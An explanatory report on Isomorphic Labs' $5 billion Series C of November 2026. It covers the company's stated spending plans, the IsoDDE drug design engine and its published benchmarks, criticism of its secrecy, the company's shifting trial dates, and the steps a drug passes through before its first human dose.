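# What Isomorphic Labs said it would do with its $5 billion Series C of November 2026

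## What did Isomorphic Labs announce in November 2026, and what did it say the money is for?

Isomorphic Labs is a London company that uses artificial intelligence to design medicines. It is owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company, and grew out of Alphabet's AI laboratory DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, set it up in November 2021 to build a business on AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of amino acids that make it up. Shape matters to drug designers because most drugs work by fitting into a protein and changing what it does. In the company's introductory post (Isomorphic Labs, 2021), Hassabis said the name comes from the idea that biology and information science may share an underlying structure, so that one maps onto the other.

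Kahn (2021) reported in *DeepMind spins out new Alphabet company focused on drug discovery* that Hassabis planned to run Isomorphic only "in its initial phase" and to stay on as head of DeepMind. Five years later he still runs both, with Max Jaderberg as Isomorphic's president. Isomorphic helped develop AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins interact with other molecules, and has since built a private set of AI models, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE). These models predict how molecules behave and help chemists design new ones. Isomorphic uses them on its own projects and on joint projects with the drugmakers Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson.

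### The round

On 17 November 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised $5 billion in a Series C. (Private companies sell new shares to investors in rounds, which are lettered in order.) Two investment firms new to the company, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, led the round. A third, Andreessen Horowitz, also invested for the first time, as did several others that Isomorphic did not name. Alphabet put in more money, as did every other earlier investor: Thrive Capital, which had led the two previous rounds; Alphabet's investment funds GV and CapitalG; and the state-backed investors MGX of Abu Dhabi, Temasek of Singapore and the UK Sovereign AI Fund.

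The company said the round was oversubscribed, meaning that investors offered more than it chose to take, but it did not say how much they offered. Its parent, Alphabet, and two of Alphabet's funds were among the investors. The company described Alphabet's contribution only as "significant", so the $5 billion total overstates outside investment by an amount that people outside the deal cannot determine.

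The Series C was the company's third round open to outside investors and by far the largest. Isomorphic Labs (2025) raised $600 million in March 2025, in what it called its first external round, and Isomorphic Labs (2026) raised a further $2.1 billion in its Series B in May 2026. The three rounds total $7.7 billion, which matches the figure in MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026), and the Series C accounts for almost two thirds of it. pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026) gives the total since 2021 as "more than" $7.7 billion. That is probably also right, because Alphabet had already invested before March 2025 and the three rounds don't include that money.

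Isomorphic did not disclose its valuation, the price the deal put on the whole company. The figure in most coverage, about $50 billion, comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg before the round closed. In early October they gave a range of $40 billion to $50 billion, according to *Alphabet spinoff Isomorphic Labs reportedly raising funding at up to $50B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). By 4 November they put it at about $50 billion but warned that details could still change, according to *Isomorphic Labs valuation could hit $50bn in a $5bn funding round* (Dina, 2026). If that valuation held, the $5 billion bought roughly a tenth of the company.

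### The path of a drug

Most of what Isomorphic said about the money refers to a stage of drug development. The work starts with choosing a target, the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that the drug should act on. Researchers need grounds to think that blocking or boosting the target will help patients. A large trial can prove them wrong years later, even if the drug acts on the target exactly as intended.

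Chemists then look for molecules that attach to the target, and improve them over many cycles of design and testing. A molecule should attach tightly to the target, avoid affecting other proteins, reach the right tissue and last long enough in the body to work. A change that improves one of these properties often worsens another. When a molecule does well enough on all of them, the company picks it for development, and it becomes a candidate. Until then, the company has a programme (a project to find a drug for some target or disease) without a candidate.

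Preclinical work is all the laboratory and animal research done on a drug before it is tested in people, from the first experiment on cells to the last animal study. Near the end of this work, a drug candidate needs formal safety studies, in which toxicologists give animals increasing doses to learn which organs the drug harms and at what dose. They use the results to choose a cautious first dose for people. The company then makes a regulatory submission, asking a drug regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration for permission to begin human trials, a step that comes long before any approval to sell the drug. The submission contains the animal results, the manufacturing method and the trial plan.

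Human trials come in three stages. Phase 1 mainly tests safety and dose, typically in a few dozen people. They are often healthy volunteers, but cancer drugs usually go straight to patients because many are too toxic for healthy people. Phase 2 looks for early signs of benefit, usually in up to a few hundred people who have the disease. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or the standard treatment in larger groups, often thousands, to establish whether it helps. If it does, the company files a second, much bigger application for approval to sell the drug. The whole path commonly takes ten years or more, and most candidates that enter Phase 1 never complete it. Isomorphic had not reached Phase 1 when it raised the $5 billion. Jaderberg had told a London conference two weeks earlier that its drug work was still preclinical, as Dina reported.

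### The uses that the company named

In the November release Isomorphic set out its plans for the money in one short paragraph. It contains five stated plans:

- Maturing IsoDDE. The company will "continue to mature" the engine, which mainly serves the stretch between target and candidate.
- Moving into new biology "with highly advanced models". The company did not explain the phrase. Hassabis spoke in the same release of foundational biology models and of understanding disease as a system, so the likeliest meaning is models of how cells and diseases behave, beyond how one molecule attaches to one protein. Models of that kind would help mostly with choosing targets.
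- Creating a "partner ecosystem" to study the mechanisms of disease, that is, the chain of molecular events that makes a person ill. Isomorphic named no members and did not say whether it has drugmakers, hospitals or universities in mind.
- Building global infrastructure for "AI-led bioengineering". This is the vaguest of the five. The term could cover computers, automated laboratories, offices or all of them, and the company left it undefined.
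- Building translational and clinical capacity. Translational work links laboratory findings to patients, for example by choosing doses, patient groups and measurable signs that a drug is having an effect. Clinical development is the running of the trials themselves. Isomorphic called this a "continued build", so some of it already exists.

Translational and clinical capacity is the only one of these that the company explicitly said "proceeds" will pay for. It described the partner ecosystem and the infrastructure as things it is already creating and building, so readers have to infer from the surrounding paragraph that the new capital will fund them. That inference is safe for the infrastructure, because Jaderberg's statement connects it to the investors' backing, but for the partner ecosystem it rests only on where the company mentioned it.

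The uses can also be counted differently. The release's subtitle mentions advancing and enlarging the pipeline, the medicines Isomorphic is developing alone and with partners. EconoTimes' *Isomorphic Labs Raises $5 Billion to Advance AI Drug Programs* (2026) lists support for in-house and partner programmes among the uses, while pharmaphorum summarises the plan as simulation models, pipeline and infrastructure. The lists differ mostly in how they group the uses, since the engine and the clinical capacity are both for work on the pipeline.

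The order of the list does not indicate how much money each item will get. Late trials are usually the most expensive part of developing a drug, but a company that has yet to start its first trial cannot spend much on them soon. Clinical work may therefore take a modest share at first and a very large one later, if the drug candidates reach late trials.

According to Dina (2026), in *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks*, Hassabis told Bloomberg on the day of the announcement that the money would speed up the move towards clinical trials, as the release also said. He added that it would take the company beyond small molecules into "pretty much all modalities", or types of drug. Manufacturers make small molecules by chemical synthesis, and patients can often take them as a pill. The main alternative Hassabis mentioned is biologics, which are large molecules,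 such as antibodies, usually made in living cells.

This seems slightly inconsistent with the company's publicity, which since at least March 2025 has described its engine as working across several modalities. Both can be true if the models handle antibodies but most of the drug projects so far concern small molecules. That is plausible because Isomorphic's 2024 deals with Lilly and Novartis were for small molecules, as MoveTheNeedle.news notes. On this reading, expanding into other modalities is a plan for what the company will make with the engine, and it is more concrete than most of the release.

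Hassabis also told Bloomberg that Isomorphic has more than 20 programmes under way and is trying to build a platform for "hundreds of drugs a year", though he gave no date for reaching that number. He also declined to give a new target date for the first trial. Bloomberg noted in the same report that no regulator has yet approved an AI-designed drug.

### What the company left out, and how far to trust the rest

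In the release, Isomorphic did not divide the $5 billion among the uses or say over how many years it expects to spend it. It named no drug candidate and gave no trial date, headcount or hiring target. It reported positive preclinical results in cancer, immunology and partners' programmes without publishing the data behind them. EconoTimes also noted that Isomorphic did not disclose ownership terms or how much each investor paid.

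Some of this silence is ordinary, because drug companies hide their targets and molecules from competitors, and a private company has no duty to publish a spending plan. But the plans Isomorphic did state are so broad that almost any spending on drug discovery would fit them, so an outsider could rarely show that the company had departed from them.

A press release is weak evidence of future spending for other reasons too. The company writes it to attract partners, staff and later investors, chooses what to include, and can change its plans without telling anyone. A company that sells shares to the public has to publish a prospectus, which under American rules must give the main purposes of the money and the approximate amount for each, or say that the company has no specific plan. Investors can sue over material falsehoods in it. Even a prospectus usually leaves management some room to change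 its mind, but readers can compare later spending with any amounts it gives. Greenoaks and Sequoia presumably saw similar forecasts before they and the other investors put in $5 billion, but the public did not.

Annual accounts are better evidence still, because they record what a company has already done with its money, and an auditor normally checks them. *Isomorphic Labs Limited*, a summary by the data service Endole of the accounts filed by Isomorphic's British company, lists £25.99 million in the bank at the end of 2024, total assets of £213.43 million and 125 employees, 54 more than a year earlier. The press releases for the company's three funding rounds don't contain figures like these.

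The drawback of accounts is that they appear late. Isomorphic filed its 2024 accounts on 30 September 2025. If it keeps to that schedule, its 2026 accounts will appear around September 2027 and will cover only the first six weeks after the Series C. The 2027 accounts, which will cover the first full year in which it can spend the money, would follow in the autumn of 2028.

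## What does it mean to scale the drug design engine, IsoDDE?

Isomorphic Labs wrote in its November release that it is "scaling" IsoDDE and will continue to mature it, but didn't define either term. In May, it quoted Hassabis as saying that the focus was on "scaling our technology to its full potential", which is no more exact. In machine learning, scaling a model normally means training a larger version on more data with more computing power, because accuracy tends to rise with all of these. Isomorphic also seems to mean widening what the engine does, from single proteins to whole diseases and from small molecules to other types of drug. So far there is much more public evidence for the engine's accuracy on single proteins than for this wider role.

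### What the engine does

A chemist starting on a protein that nobody has drugged before might use IsoDDE's models in roughly the following order.

The chemist first needs to know where on the protein a drug could attach. Most small molecules sit in pockets, which are hollows in the protein's surface with a suitable shape and chemistry. The engine uses the protein's amino acid sequence to rank parts of the protein by how likely they are to form a pocket. Some pockets, called cryptic pockets, open only when a molecule attaches, so a laboratory image of the protein alone does not show them.

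The next step is co-folding, in which a model takes a protein's sequence and a molecule's chemical structure and predicts where the atoms of both will sit once the two have joined. Older docking programs usually hold the protein rigid and try to fit the molecule into it. Co-folding predicts both shapes together, which matters because many proteins change shape to make room for a drug (induced fit). The model makes several predictions from different random starting points, or seeds, scores its confidence in each and puts the highest-scoring one first.

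A chemist can see from the joint shape which parts of the molecule touch the protein and which parts could change. The shape doesn't show how strongly the two hold together, so another model estimates that strength, called the binding affinity. A drug that binds tightly can often work at a lower dose, leaving less of it to affect other proteins.

The engine also predicts how antibodies attach to their targets. An antibody attaches to its target with six loops at the tip of each arm. Five of them usually take one of a few known shapes. The sixth, CDR-H3, varies widely between antibodies, which makes it the hardest to predict. It also often makes the most important contacts with the target, so it is the loop designers most need to get right.

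All of these models assess molecules that someone has already designed. Isomorphic Labs says on its home page that the engine also has generative models, which propose new molecules. The generative models propose a batch, the predictive models score each molecule on affinity, solubility, ability to cross cell membranes and other required properties, and the next batch builds on the best molecules from the last. No molecule is best on every property, so the search aims for the Pareto frontier, the set of molecules in which no property can improve without another getting worse. Chemists choose a few molecules from that set and make them in the laboratory.

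Isomorphic has published very little about how IsoDDE works. In February 2026, Ewen Callaway reported in Nature that the company has no plans to reveal its "secret sauce" (reprinted in Scientific American as *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*). Jaderberg told Callaway only that the models are "profoundly different" from other groups' and that the gains came from computing power, data and algorithms together. Michael Schaarschmidt, the company's director of machine learning, said that the data strategy includes public data, computer-generated synthetic data and data that the company tries to license, but he did not give the proportions.

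### The February 2026 results

On 10 February 2026 Isomorphic Labs released a 27-page technical report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE*. It covers some of the engine's abilities, all of them kinds of prediction. The figures below come from a trade-press account, *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*. The company gave the main comparisons in its own summary the same day (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). One of the models compared, Boltz-2, is an open-source system from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

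| Test | Measure | IsoDDE | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs N' Poses, structures least like the training data | Small molecules placed correctly | 50% | AlphaFold 3: 23.3% |
| FoldBench, small molecules | Correct predictions | 75.99% | AlphaFold 3: 64.90% |
| FoldBench, antibodies | Correct predictions | 75.58% | AlphaFold 3: 47.90% |
| 334 new antibody–target structures | High-accuracy predictions | 39% | AlphaFold 3: 17%; Boltz-2: 2% |
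| The same 334 structures | CDR-H3 loop within 2 ångströms | 70% | AlphaFold 3: 58%; Boltz-2: 43% |
| FEP+ 4 | Correlation with measured affinity | 0.85 | FEP+ (physics simulation): 0.78 |
| OpenFE | Correlation with measured affinity | 0.73 | FEP+: 0.72 |
| CASP16 | Correlation with measured affinity | 0.75 | Next best method: 0.65 |
| Pockets, from sequence alone | Score out of 1 | 0.75 | P2Rank (open-source program): 0.51 |
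| Cryptic pockets only | Score out of 1 | 0.17 | P2Rank: 0.10 |

The first row supports the MoveTheNeedle.news report that IsoDDE succeeded on about half of the least familiar structures and AlphaFold 3 on about a quarter. Runs N' Poses consists of 2,600 detailed structures of proteins with small molecules attached, according to *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026). The structures come from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures determined by experiment. Researchers usually count a prediction as correct if the molecule lies on average within 2 ångströms of its real position, the threshold used in *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (2026). Two ångströms is slightly more than the length of a typical bond between two carbon atoms.

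The benchmark groups structures by their similarity to the data used to train earlier models. A model can score well on a familiar protein by reproducing how similar molecules sat in similar pockets, but a drug designer working on a new target has no such precedents. The hardest group therefore matters most to Isomorphic's case, but it is small. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026), from another team, reports tests on 83 structures from that group, containing 90 small molecules. If Isomorphic's test was about the same size, IsoDDE placed 45 molecules correctly and AlphaFold 3 placed 21, and chance could shift either percentage by nine or ten points. The gap is very unlikely to be luck, and the trade-press account describes it as statistically significant, but the exact ratio between the two models' success rates is uncertain. IsoDDE's lead is smaller on FoldBench's small molecules,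 at 11 points.

The antibody results improved when Isomorphic used more computing power for each prediction. With 1,000 seeds per structure, the share of high-accuracy predictions rose from 39% to 59%, and the share of CDR-H3 loops predicted to within 2 ångströms rose from 70% to 84%.

In the affinity results, a correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates rise exactly in line with the measured values, and 0 would mean no relation. The established method, free-energy perturbation, calculates the difference in how tightly two molecules bind by simulating the atoms' movements while gradually turning one molecule into the other. It is slow and needs a good experimental structure to start from. IsoDDE clearly beat it on FEP+ 4 and practically tied with it on OpenFE. A tie is still useful, because IsoDDE needs no experimental structure and, according to the company, takes a fraction of the time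 and cost. CASP16 was a 2024 contest in which entrants made predictions before the organisers released the measurements. Isomorphic most likely ran IsoDDE on the same problems afterwards, which is a weaker test than entering.

Isomorphic Labs also wrote that the engine finds pockets nearly as well as fragment soaking, in which researchers soak protein crystals in small chemical fragments to see where the fragments stick. That may be true of ordinary pockets, but the engine's score of 0.17 on cryptic ones, although better than P2Rank's, implies many false leads that a laboratory would have to rule out.

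The company's main example of a cryptic pocket was on cereblon, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for destruction. Thalidomide-type drugs for blood cancers all attach to the same pocket on it. *Identification of an allosteric site on the E3 ligase adapter cereblon* (Dippon et al., 2026) reported the experimental discovery of a second, hidden site, which binds a molecule called SB-405483. IsoDDE located both sites from the protein's sequence alone. When Isomorphic then supplied the molecules, the engine placed them within 0.12 and 0.33 ångströms of their true positions. But the structure had been public since 19 November 2025, according to SWISS-MODEL's entry *Crystal structure of Cereblon-DDB1 in complex with SB-405483 and Lenalidomide* (2025). The company could therefore have known the answer and chosen to publish a case in which the engine succeeded. A prediction published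 before the experiment would have been stronger evidence.

### What a better affinity estimate saves

Suppose a chemist has 200 designs for a target. Twenty of them bind tightly enough to pursue, but nobody knows which, and the chemist can afford to make and test only 20. At an assumed $3,000 each, the batch costs $60,000. If the chemist picks at random, about two of the compounds tested will bind tightly enough, so each of those costs about $30,000 to find.

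Now suppose the chemist makes the 20 designs that a model ranks highest, and that the model's estimates and the true affinities both follow a bell curve. If the two correlate at 0.78, as they did for FEP+ on the first benchmark, about 11 of the 20 will be good. At IsoDDE's correlation of 0.85, about 12 will be good. The cost per good compound falls to about $5,500 with FEP+ and about $4,800 with IsoDDE.

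Most of the saving therefore comes from having a good predictor, and IsoDDE's extra accuracy spares the chemist one or two wasted compounds per batch. Its speed probably matters more. Chemists tend to reserve slow physics simulations for a shortlist, whereas a fast model could rank 20,000 designs instead of 200. The best 20 of 20,000 should bind more tightly than the best 20 of 200, if the model stays accurate on the more unusual molecules that a wider search finds. The example also considers only affinity, and a drug needs other properties too.

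### Testing a private engine

AlphaFold's developers described their systems in journal articles and let other researchers use them. Isomorphic has kept IsoDDE to itself, so nobody outside the company can run it on a new test or find out why it scores higher. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who is building open versions of AlphaFold, told Scientific American that IsoDDE is a major advance "on the scale of an AlphaFold4". He was especially impressed by its accuracy on unfamiliar molecules, but added that "we know nothing of the details".

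The report does not show how much of the gain comes from private data. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at the drugmaker Takeda, pointed out on X that it followed extensive efforts by Isomorphic to partner with industry and potentially gain access to companies' unpublished structures. This matters for the headline result because the benchmark measures how unfamiliar a protein is by comparing it with public structures. A protein that is new to AlphaFold 3 might resemble one in a private collection used to develop IsoDDE. Isomorphic Labs describes the hardest structures as highly dissimilar to IsoDDE's own training data, but outsiders cannot check this.

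People outside Isomorphic also cannot test IsoDDE for known weaknesses of earlier co-folding models. For example, when researchers altered proteins so that the binding site was physically blocked, those models still placed the molecule there with high confidence.

The company has not really answered the objection. Jaderberg told Callaway that he hopes the report will "galvanize" other teams building such tools. Isomorphic did use several public benchmarks, on which rivals can run their own models. But Jaderberg said the company has other versions of the engine, including some for work with partners, that draw on different data. The published scores may therefore not apply to the versions Isomorphic uses to design drugs.

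Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubted that proprietary data had been essential to the results. Corso's own team was finding plenty of room for improvement with the data already available. A model released five months later supports this view, at least for antibodies. The OpenDDE Project's *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) introduced the model, which was trained on published data collections and has code that anyone can use. It predicted 70.0% of FoldBench's antibody structures correctly. Judged by the scores that Isomorphic reported, that result closes about four fifths of the gap between AlphaFold 3 and IsoDDE.

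The project's claim to have reached "IsoDDE-level" accuracy is generous, since IsoDDE scored 75.58% and the same paper reports a remaining gap. The comparison is also rough, because each developer ran its own model and they may have allowed different numbers of attempts per structure. OpenDDE only predicts structures so far, but its developers plan to add affinity estimates and the design of new molecules.

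They also tripled the width of a central component of AlphaFold 3's design, so that component takes about nine times as much computation to run. Comparing several models, they found that antibody accuracy rises smoothly with the computing power used in training, but with diminishing gains. If IsoDDE follows the same curve, each further improvement from size alone will take more computing power than the last, and Isomorphic's computing supply will matter more.

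Such models can also improve without getting larger. On FoldBench's antibodies, OpenDDE produced at least one correct prediction for 81.9% of structures but ranked a correct one first for only 70.0%. Better ranking could recover some of that difference.

The OpenDDE team also built a test from 164 recently released antibody structures, too new for earlier models to have learned from. OpenDDE got 66.4% right and the best rival got 51.0%. Isomorphic could answer much of the criticism, without revealing how IsoDDE works, by letting an independent group run it on a similar set.

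### Jaderberg's account of five years' work

The February results concern prediction. The main public source of evidence that the engine can design molecules is an article Jaderberg wrote for the company's fifth anniversary in autumn 2026. *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), summarises the article very enthusiastically.

The article's worked example is a protein that Jaderberg called only "Target D". A drug designer told the engine what the target was, how the drug should change its activity, how selective the drug should be, how soluble it had to be, and how well it had to enter cells. An AI design agent then spent two to four days searching for suitable molecules. An agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, using the results so far to decide what to try next. This one began by trying many different chemical skeletons, then concentrated on the most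 promising regions of chemical space and refined the molecules there.

Chemists estimate that there are about 10^60 possible small molecules. Drug companies traditionally begin by screening libraries of 100,000 to a billion. On a map of possible molecules for Target D, such a library covered one small patch, while the agent's search covered all of the most desirable region.

Researchers compared the agent's molecules with reference molecules from the scientific literature, which had taken human experts three to five years to develop. According to Phoenix, dose-response curves showed the AI-designed molecules doing extremely well in every respect, making them ideal starting points for further development. Phoenix also says the engine discovered new biological mechanisms and designed molecules that open previously unknown pockets, and that laboratory experiments confirmed what those molecules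 do.

If these accounts are accurate, they are more relevant to making drugs than any benchmark score, since they involve new molecules that somebody made and tested. But Phoenix names neither the target nor the molecules and gives no measurements. A dose-response curve records how strongly a molecule acts as the dose rises, so it cannot by itself establish solubility or safety. The comparison of days with years also overstates the engine's advantage, because the days cover only the computer search, while the experts' years presumably included making and testing compounds. A starting point also needs further work before it becomes a candidate. The case is reasonable evidence that the engine can shorten the early search, but it provides little evidence about the later work.

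### Biology models and agents

A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Isomorphic has not said what the "foundational biology models" mentioned in its November release will take in or predict. A useful one might estimate what happens inside a diseased cell when a drug blocks a particular protein.

The release also mentions "powerful proprietary agents" that reason over complex biological systems. The agent in the Target D case searched through chemistry, whereas an agent for biology might gather evidence about a disease, propose a protein to block, use the company's models to predict the effects of blocking it and revise its proposal. Isomorphic had this ambition before the funding round. Air Street Press' *From move 37 to drug design*, an investor's write-up of a 2025 talk by Jaderberg, describes AI models as reasoning agents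 that Isomorphic wanted to make fluent in biology. The release describes agents as already part of the company's work, so the new money would extend them.

Disease is much harder to model than binding. Binding involves a couple of molecules and follows well-understood physics. The Protein Data Bank holds more than 200,000 structures that a model can learn from, and an experiment can often check a prediction within weeks. A disease involves many kinds of cell interacting over years. When a drug blocks one protein, cells may compensate by making more of another, and the effect may differ between tissues and between patients.

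The data are also harder to learn from. A protein that is unusually abundant in patients may cause their illness, result from it or have nothing to do with it, and researchers often cannot tell which from measurements of patients alone. Experiments on cells and mice can test for causes, but their results often do not hold in people. A clinical trial is the most direct test of whether blocking a protein helps patients, but companies have tested only a small fraction of human proteins this way. Shared projects to collect biological data could ease the shortage of measurements from cells, but not of results from patients.

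So Isomorphic could perfect the present engine and still design excellent molecules for the wrong proteins. The full title of the blog post *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds* adds "We Still Can't Tell You If They Work". Choosing the wrong protein is a common reason drugs fail in clinical trials. Good biology models would address this problem, but Isomorphic has not yet published test results for them like those it published for binding.

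### "Pretty much all modalities"

The ambition Hassabis described to Bloomberg predates the round. In *The Quest to ‘Solve All Diseases’ with AI*, a 2025 podcast from Sequoia Capital, which later co-led the Series C, Jaderberg said that Isomorphic wanted a general engine that would not be tied to one target "or even a single modality". In a November 2025 interview with Isomorphic Labs (2025), he described the company's portfolio, not only its engine, as "multi-modality". Some work on other types of drug had probably begun by then, a year before the round, and the money would expand it.

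Biologics are the most likely next step, because antibodies are proteins and IsoDDE already predicts how they attach to their targets. Antibodies can also bind to large, flat surfaces that have no pocket for a small molecule. But the February evidence on antibodies covers only shape, and the FEP+ 4 and OpenFE tests of binding strength used small molecules. Designing a new antibody to bind at a chosen site is also harder than predicting how an existing one binds.

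Antibodies also have to meet different requirements. Living cells must be able to produce them in large amounts, they must not clump together at the high concentrations that injections need, and they should not provoke the patient's immune system. Isomorphic would need models and laboratory data for each of these properties, and little of what it has learned about whether a pill dissolves or crosses the gut wall would apply. "Pretty much all modalities" could also include RNA medicines and cell therapies, for which the February results offer no evidence.

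## How close are the company's drugs to human trials?

Isomorphic had not started human trials of any drug when it announced the Series C, pharmaphorum reported. The first trial will probably not start before 2027. The company says its leading programmes are moving towards trials, but it has not disclosed which drug will go first, which disease that drug is for, or whether it has asked a regulator for permission to test it.

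### The programmes in November 2026

Most of the more than 20 programmes Hassabis cited may be far from human trials. The remarks Dina reported don't separate Isomorphic's own projects from those it shares with drugmakers, or give the stage of any project. The company's own programmes are for cancer and immune disorders.

A job advertisement suggests that Isomorphic Labs' drug programmes are at different stages. *Research Leader / Senior Research Investigator (Computational Drug Design), London*, which was online in November 2026, sought one specialist to help choose targets and find the first molecules that act on them, and another to work on active programmes, improving leads "toward candidate nomination". A lead is a promising molecule that chemists are still changing, and nomination is its selection as a candidate. So at least some of the programmes have no candidate yet, which is normal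 for a young pipeline.

Other company statements have gone further. In the May release, Isomorphic Labs quoted Jaderberg as saying the engine was "identifying viable candidates" in the company's own programmes. In late November, the company wrote on its home page that its lead internal programmes were "now advancing towards the clinic". Neither phrase commits the company to much. A "viable" candidate could be a molecule Isomorphic has formally chosen, or one it thinks good enough to choose.

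The claim of "positive preclinical results" is just as vague. For a cancer drug, it could mean that a molecule slows the growth of tumour cells in a dish, that it shrinks tumours in mice at a dose they tolerate, or that formal safety studies found a wide gap between the effective and harmful doses. Only the last result would put a drug close to a human trial. Isomorphic Labs wrote that the results were "setting the stage for clinical entry", which suggests more than cell experiments, but it published no data that would show which kind of result it had.

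The company's next news, six days after the round, was a cancer research partnership with the drugmaker MSD, not the start of a trial (Robinson, 2026, *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery*).

A first trial might not appear in a public registry either, because US law requires companies to register most later trials on the government database ClinicalTrials.gov but exempts Phase 1. Many companies register Phase 1 cancer trials anyway, partly to help patients find them. An entry would be good evidence that a trial was planned or under way, but the lack of one would be weaker evidence that there was none.

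### The changing trial date

Hassabis said in 2025 that Isomorphic would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). In July, Fortune (2025) reported that the company was preparing for its first human trials, but none had begun by the end of the year.

On 20 January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Hassabis said he expected the first trials by the end of 2026. Reuters called this a delay. According to the news site Mugglehead, Jaderberg told a London audience in April that the company was preparing for human studies, but he gave no firm timeline.

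In May, when Isomorphic announced its Series B, Hassabis told Bloomberg that he "misspoke" when he gave the original date and had been referring to "pre-clinical trials", which the company had since begun. Quartz, which reported the remark, added that he declined to name the drug or the disease. Isomorphic was still aiming to reach human trials before the end of 2026.

Some evidence supports this explanation. In June 2025 Isomorphic Labs (2025) appointed a chief medical officer, Ben Wolf, whose job included setting up a group of biomedical staff at a new American office. That would have been very late to start building a clinical team for a trial due within six months. But drug developers rarely call preclinical work "trials", and in January and April 2026 news outlets were still reporting the 2025 date as a missed target for human testing. If Hassabis did misspeak, the end of 2026 is the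 company's first real target for testing a drug in people. Otherwise it is the second, and Isomorphic missed the first by at least a year.

By November the company had stopped repeating the second date. On 2 November, Jaderberg told the Bloomberg Tech conference in London that the drug work was preclinical and described the company as in its "first innings", meaning at an early stage. Dina also quoted him as saying that preclinical data was "helping us to gear up for clinical developments". On 17 November, Hassabis declined to give Bloomberg an updated target, but said that Isomorphic was on track with its regulatory submissions and would have more to announce in 2027.

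The company will therefore probably miss its end-2026 target, although Hassabis did not withdraw it. If he had expected the company to dose someone within six weeks, he would probably have said so. He might have been saving the news for a separate announcement, but then he would have had little reason to point to 2027.

A missed date would not show that a drug had failed. First trials often slip by months because a manufactured batch fails a quality check, an animal study needs repeating, or the company replaces its first candidate with a better one. A delay would also be weak evidence about IsoDDE, since most of the work at this stage comes after chemists have settled on a molecule. A claim to be "on track" is no more informative, because Isomorphic has not published its schedule and may already have changed it.

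It is also unclear what Isomorphic would count as starting a trial. A company can date the start from when the regulator gives permission, when the first hospital opens for enrollment or when the first dose is given. If permission came in late December, Isomorphic could say it had met the target by the first definition, even if no patient received the drug until February.

According to HedgeCo.Net's *Isomorphic Labs Raised $5 Billion in a Series C* (2026), the company has said that regulatory filings for its "first oncology program" are progressing, which goes further than the other reports. The article gives no source for the oncology detail, and Dina's account of what Hassabis told Bloomberg does not tie the filings to any disease. The detail is plausible, though, because Wolf is a cancer specialist and oncology is one of the company's two named areas.

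### From candidate to first dose

After choosing a drug candidate, a company commonly needs a year to eighteen months to give it to the first person in a trial. Toxicology studies and manufacturing take up most of that time and usually overlap.

For a small molecule, regulators normally expect toxicology studies in two species, a rodent such as the rat and a non-rodent such as the dog. Toxicologists first run short studies to find a suitable range of doses, then run the formal studies under Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules on record-keeping and quality control that lets a regulator rely on the results. Animals typically receive the drug for two to four weeks, and pathologists then examine their organs under a microscope. Toxicologists also test separately for effects on the heart, breathing and nervous system, and for damage to DNA. A study with 28 days of dosing can take six months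 once preparation, tissue analysis and reporting are included.

The company uses the results to set the first human dose. Suppose the highest dose that causes no harm is 50 milligrams per kilogram in rats and 10 in dogs. Small animals generally tolerate more drug per kilogram than people do, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends dividing the rat figure by 6.2 and the dog figure by 1.8, which gives human equivalents of about 8.1 and 5.6 milligrams per kilogram. The company then divides the lower figure by at least ten for safety. The first dose would be at most about 0.56 milligrams per kilogram, or 33 milligrams for a 60-kilogram person.

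For drugs tested in patients with advanced cancer, regulators allow a higher starting dose and ask for fewer studies beforehand, because these patients have few other options and a very low dose would expose them to risk with little chance of benefit. This is one reason a cancer drug might reach a first trial soonest. Antibodies also follow different rules. Toxicologists can usefully test an antibody only in a species whose version of the target it recognises, which often means monkeys.

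**Manufacture.** A chemist can test a new molecule in the laboratory with a few milligrams, but animal studies and a first trial may together need kilograms. The company or a contractor must work out how to make the drug at that scale, turn it into a capsule or injection, and show that it stays stable in storage. The trial supply must meet Good Manufacturing Practice, which requires controlled facilities, written procedures and tests of every batch. Any significant impurity in it should also have been present in the batch given to the animals, because otherwise the safety studies would not have covered it. An antibody takes longer to prepare because the manufacturer must first engineer a line of cells that produces it reliably.

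**Submission and review.** In the United States, the company files an investigational new drug application with the FDA. The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency clears it sooner or imposes a clinical hold, which blocks the trial until the company resolves a safety concern. An ethics board must also approve the plan. In Britain, the company applies to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which reviews the trial alongside an ethics committee. Isomorphic Labs noted in written evidence to a 2026 parliamentary inquiry into personalised medicine and AI that new British rules, in force from April, include a 14-day assessment route for Phase 1 trials. Questions from either regulator can add weeks.

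Each hospital or clinic running a trial has to agree a contract, train its staff and receive the drug before it can enrol anyone. Specialised units can recruit healthy volunteers quickly, but a cancer trial may need several hospitals, particularly if only patients with a certain mutation qualify. Doctors then usually give the drug to one person and watch for bad reactions before they treat the next.

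This stage can take longer than the regulator's review. Isomorphic Labs said in the same evidence that it takes an average of 122 days for commercial trials in Britain, within the government's target of 150. That average covers trials of every phase, and a dedicated Phase 1 unit may be faster.

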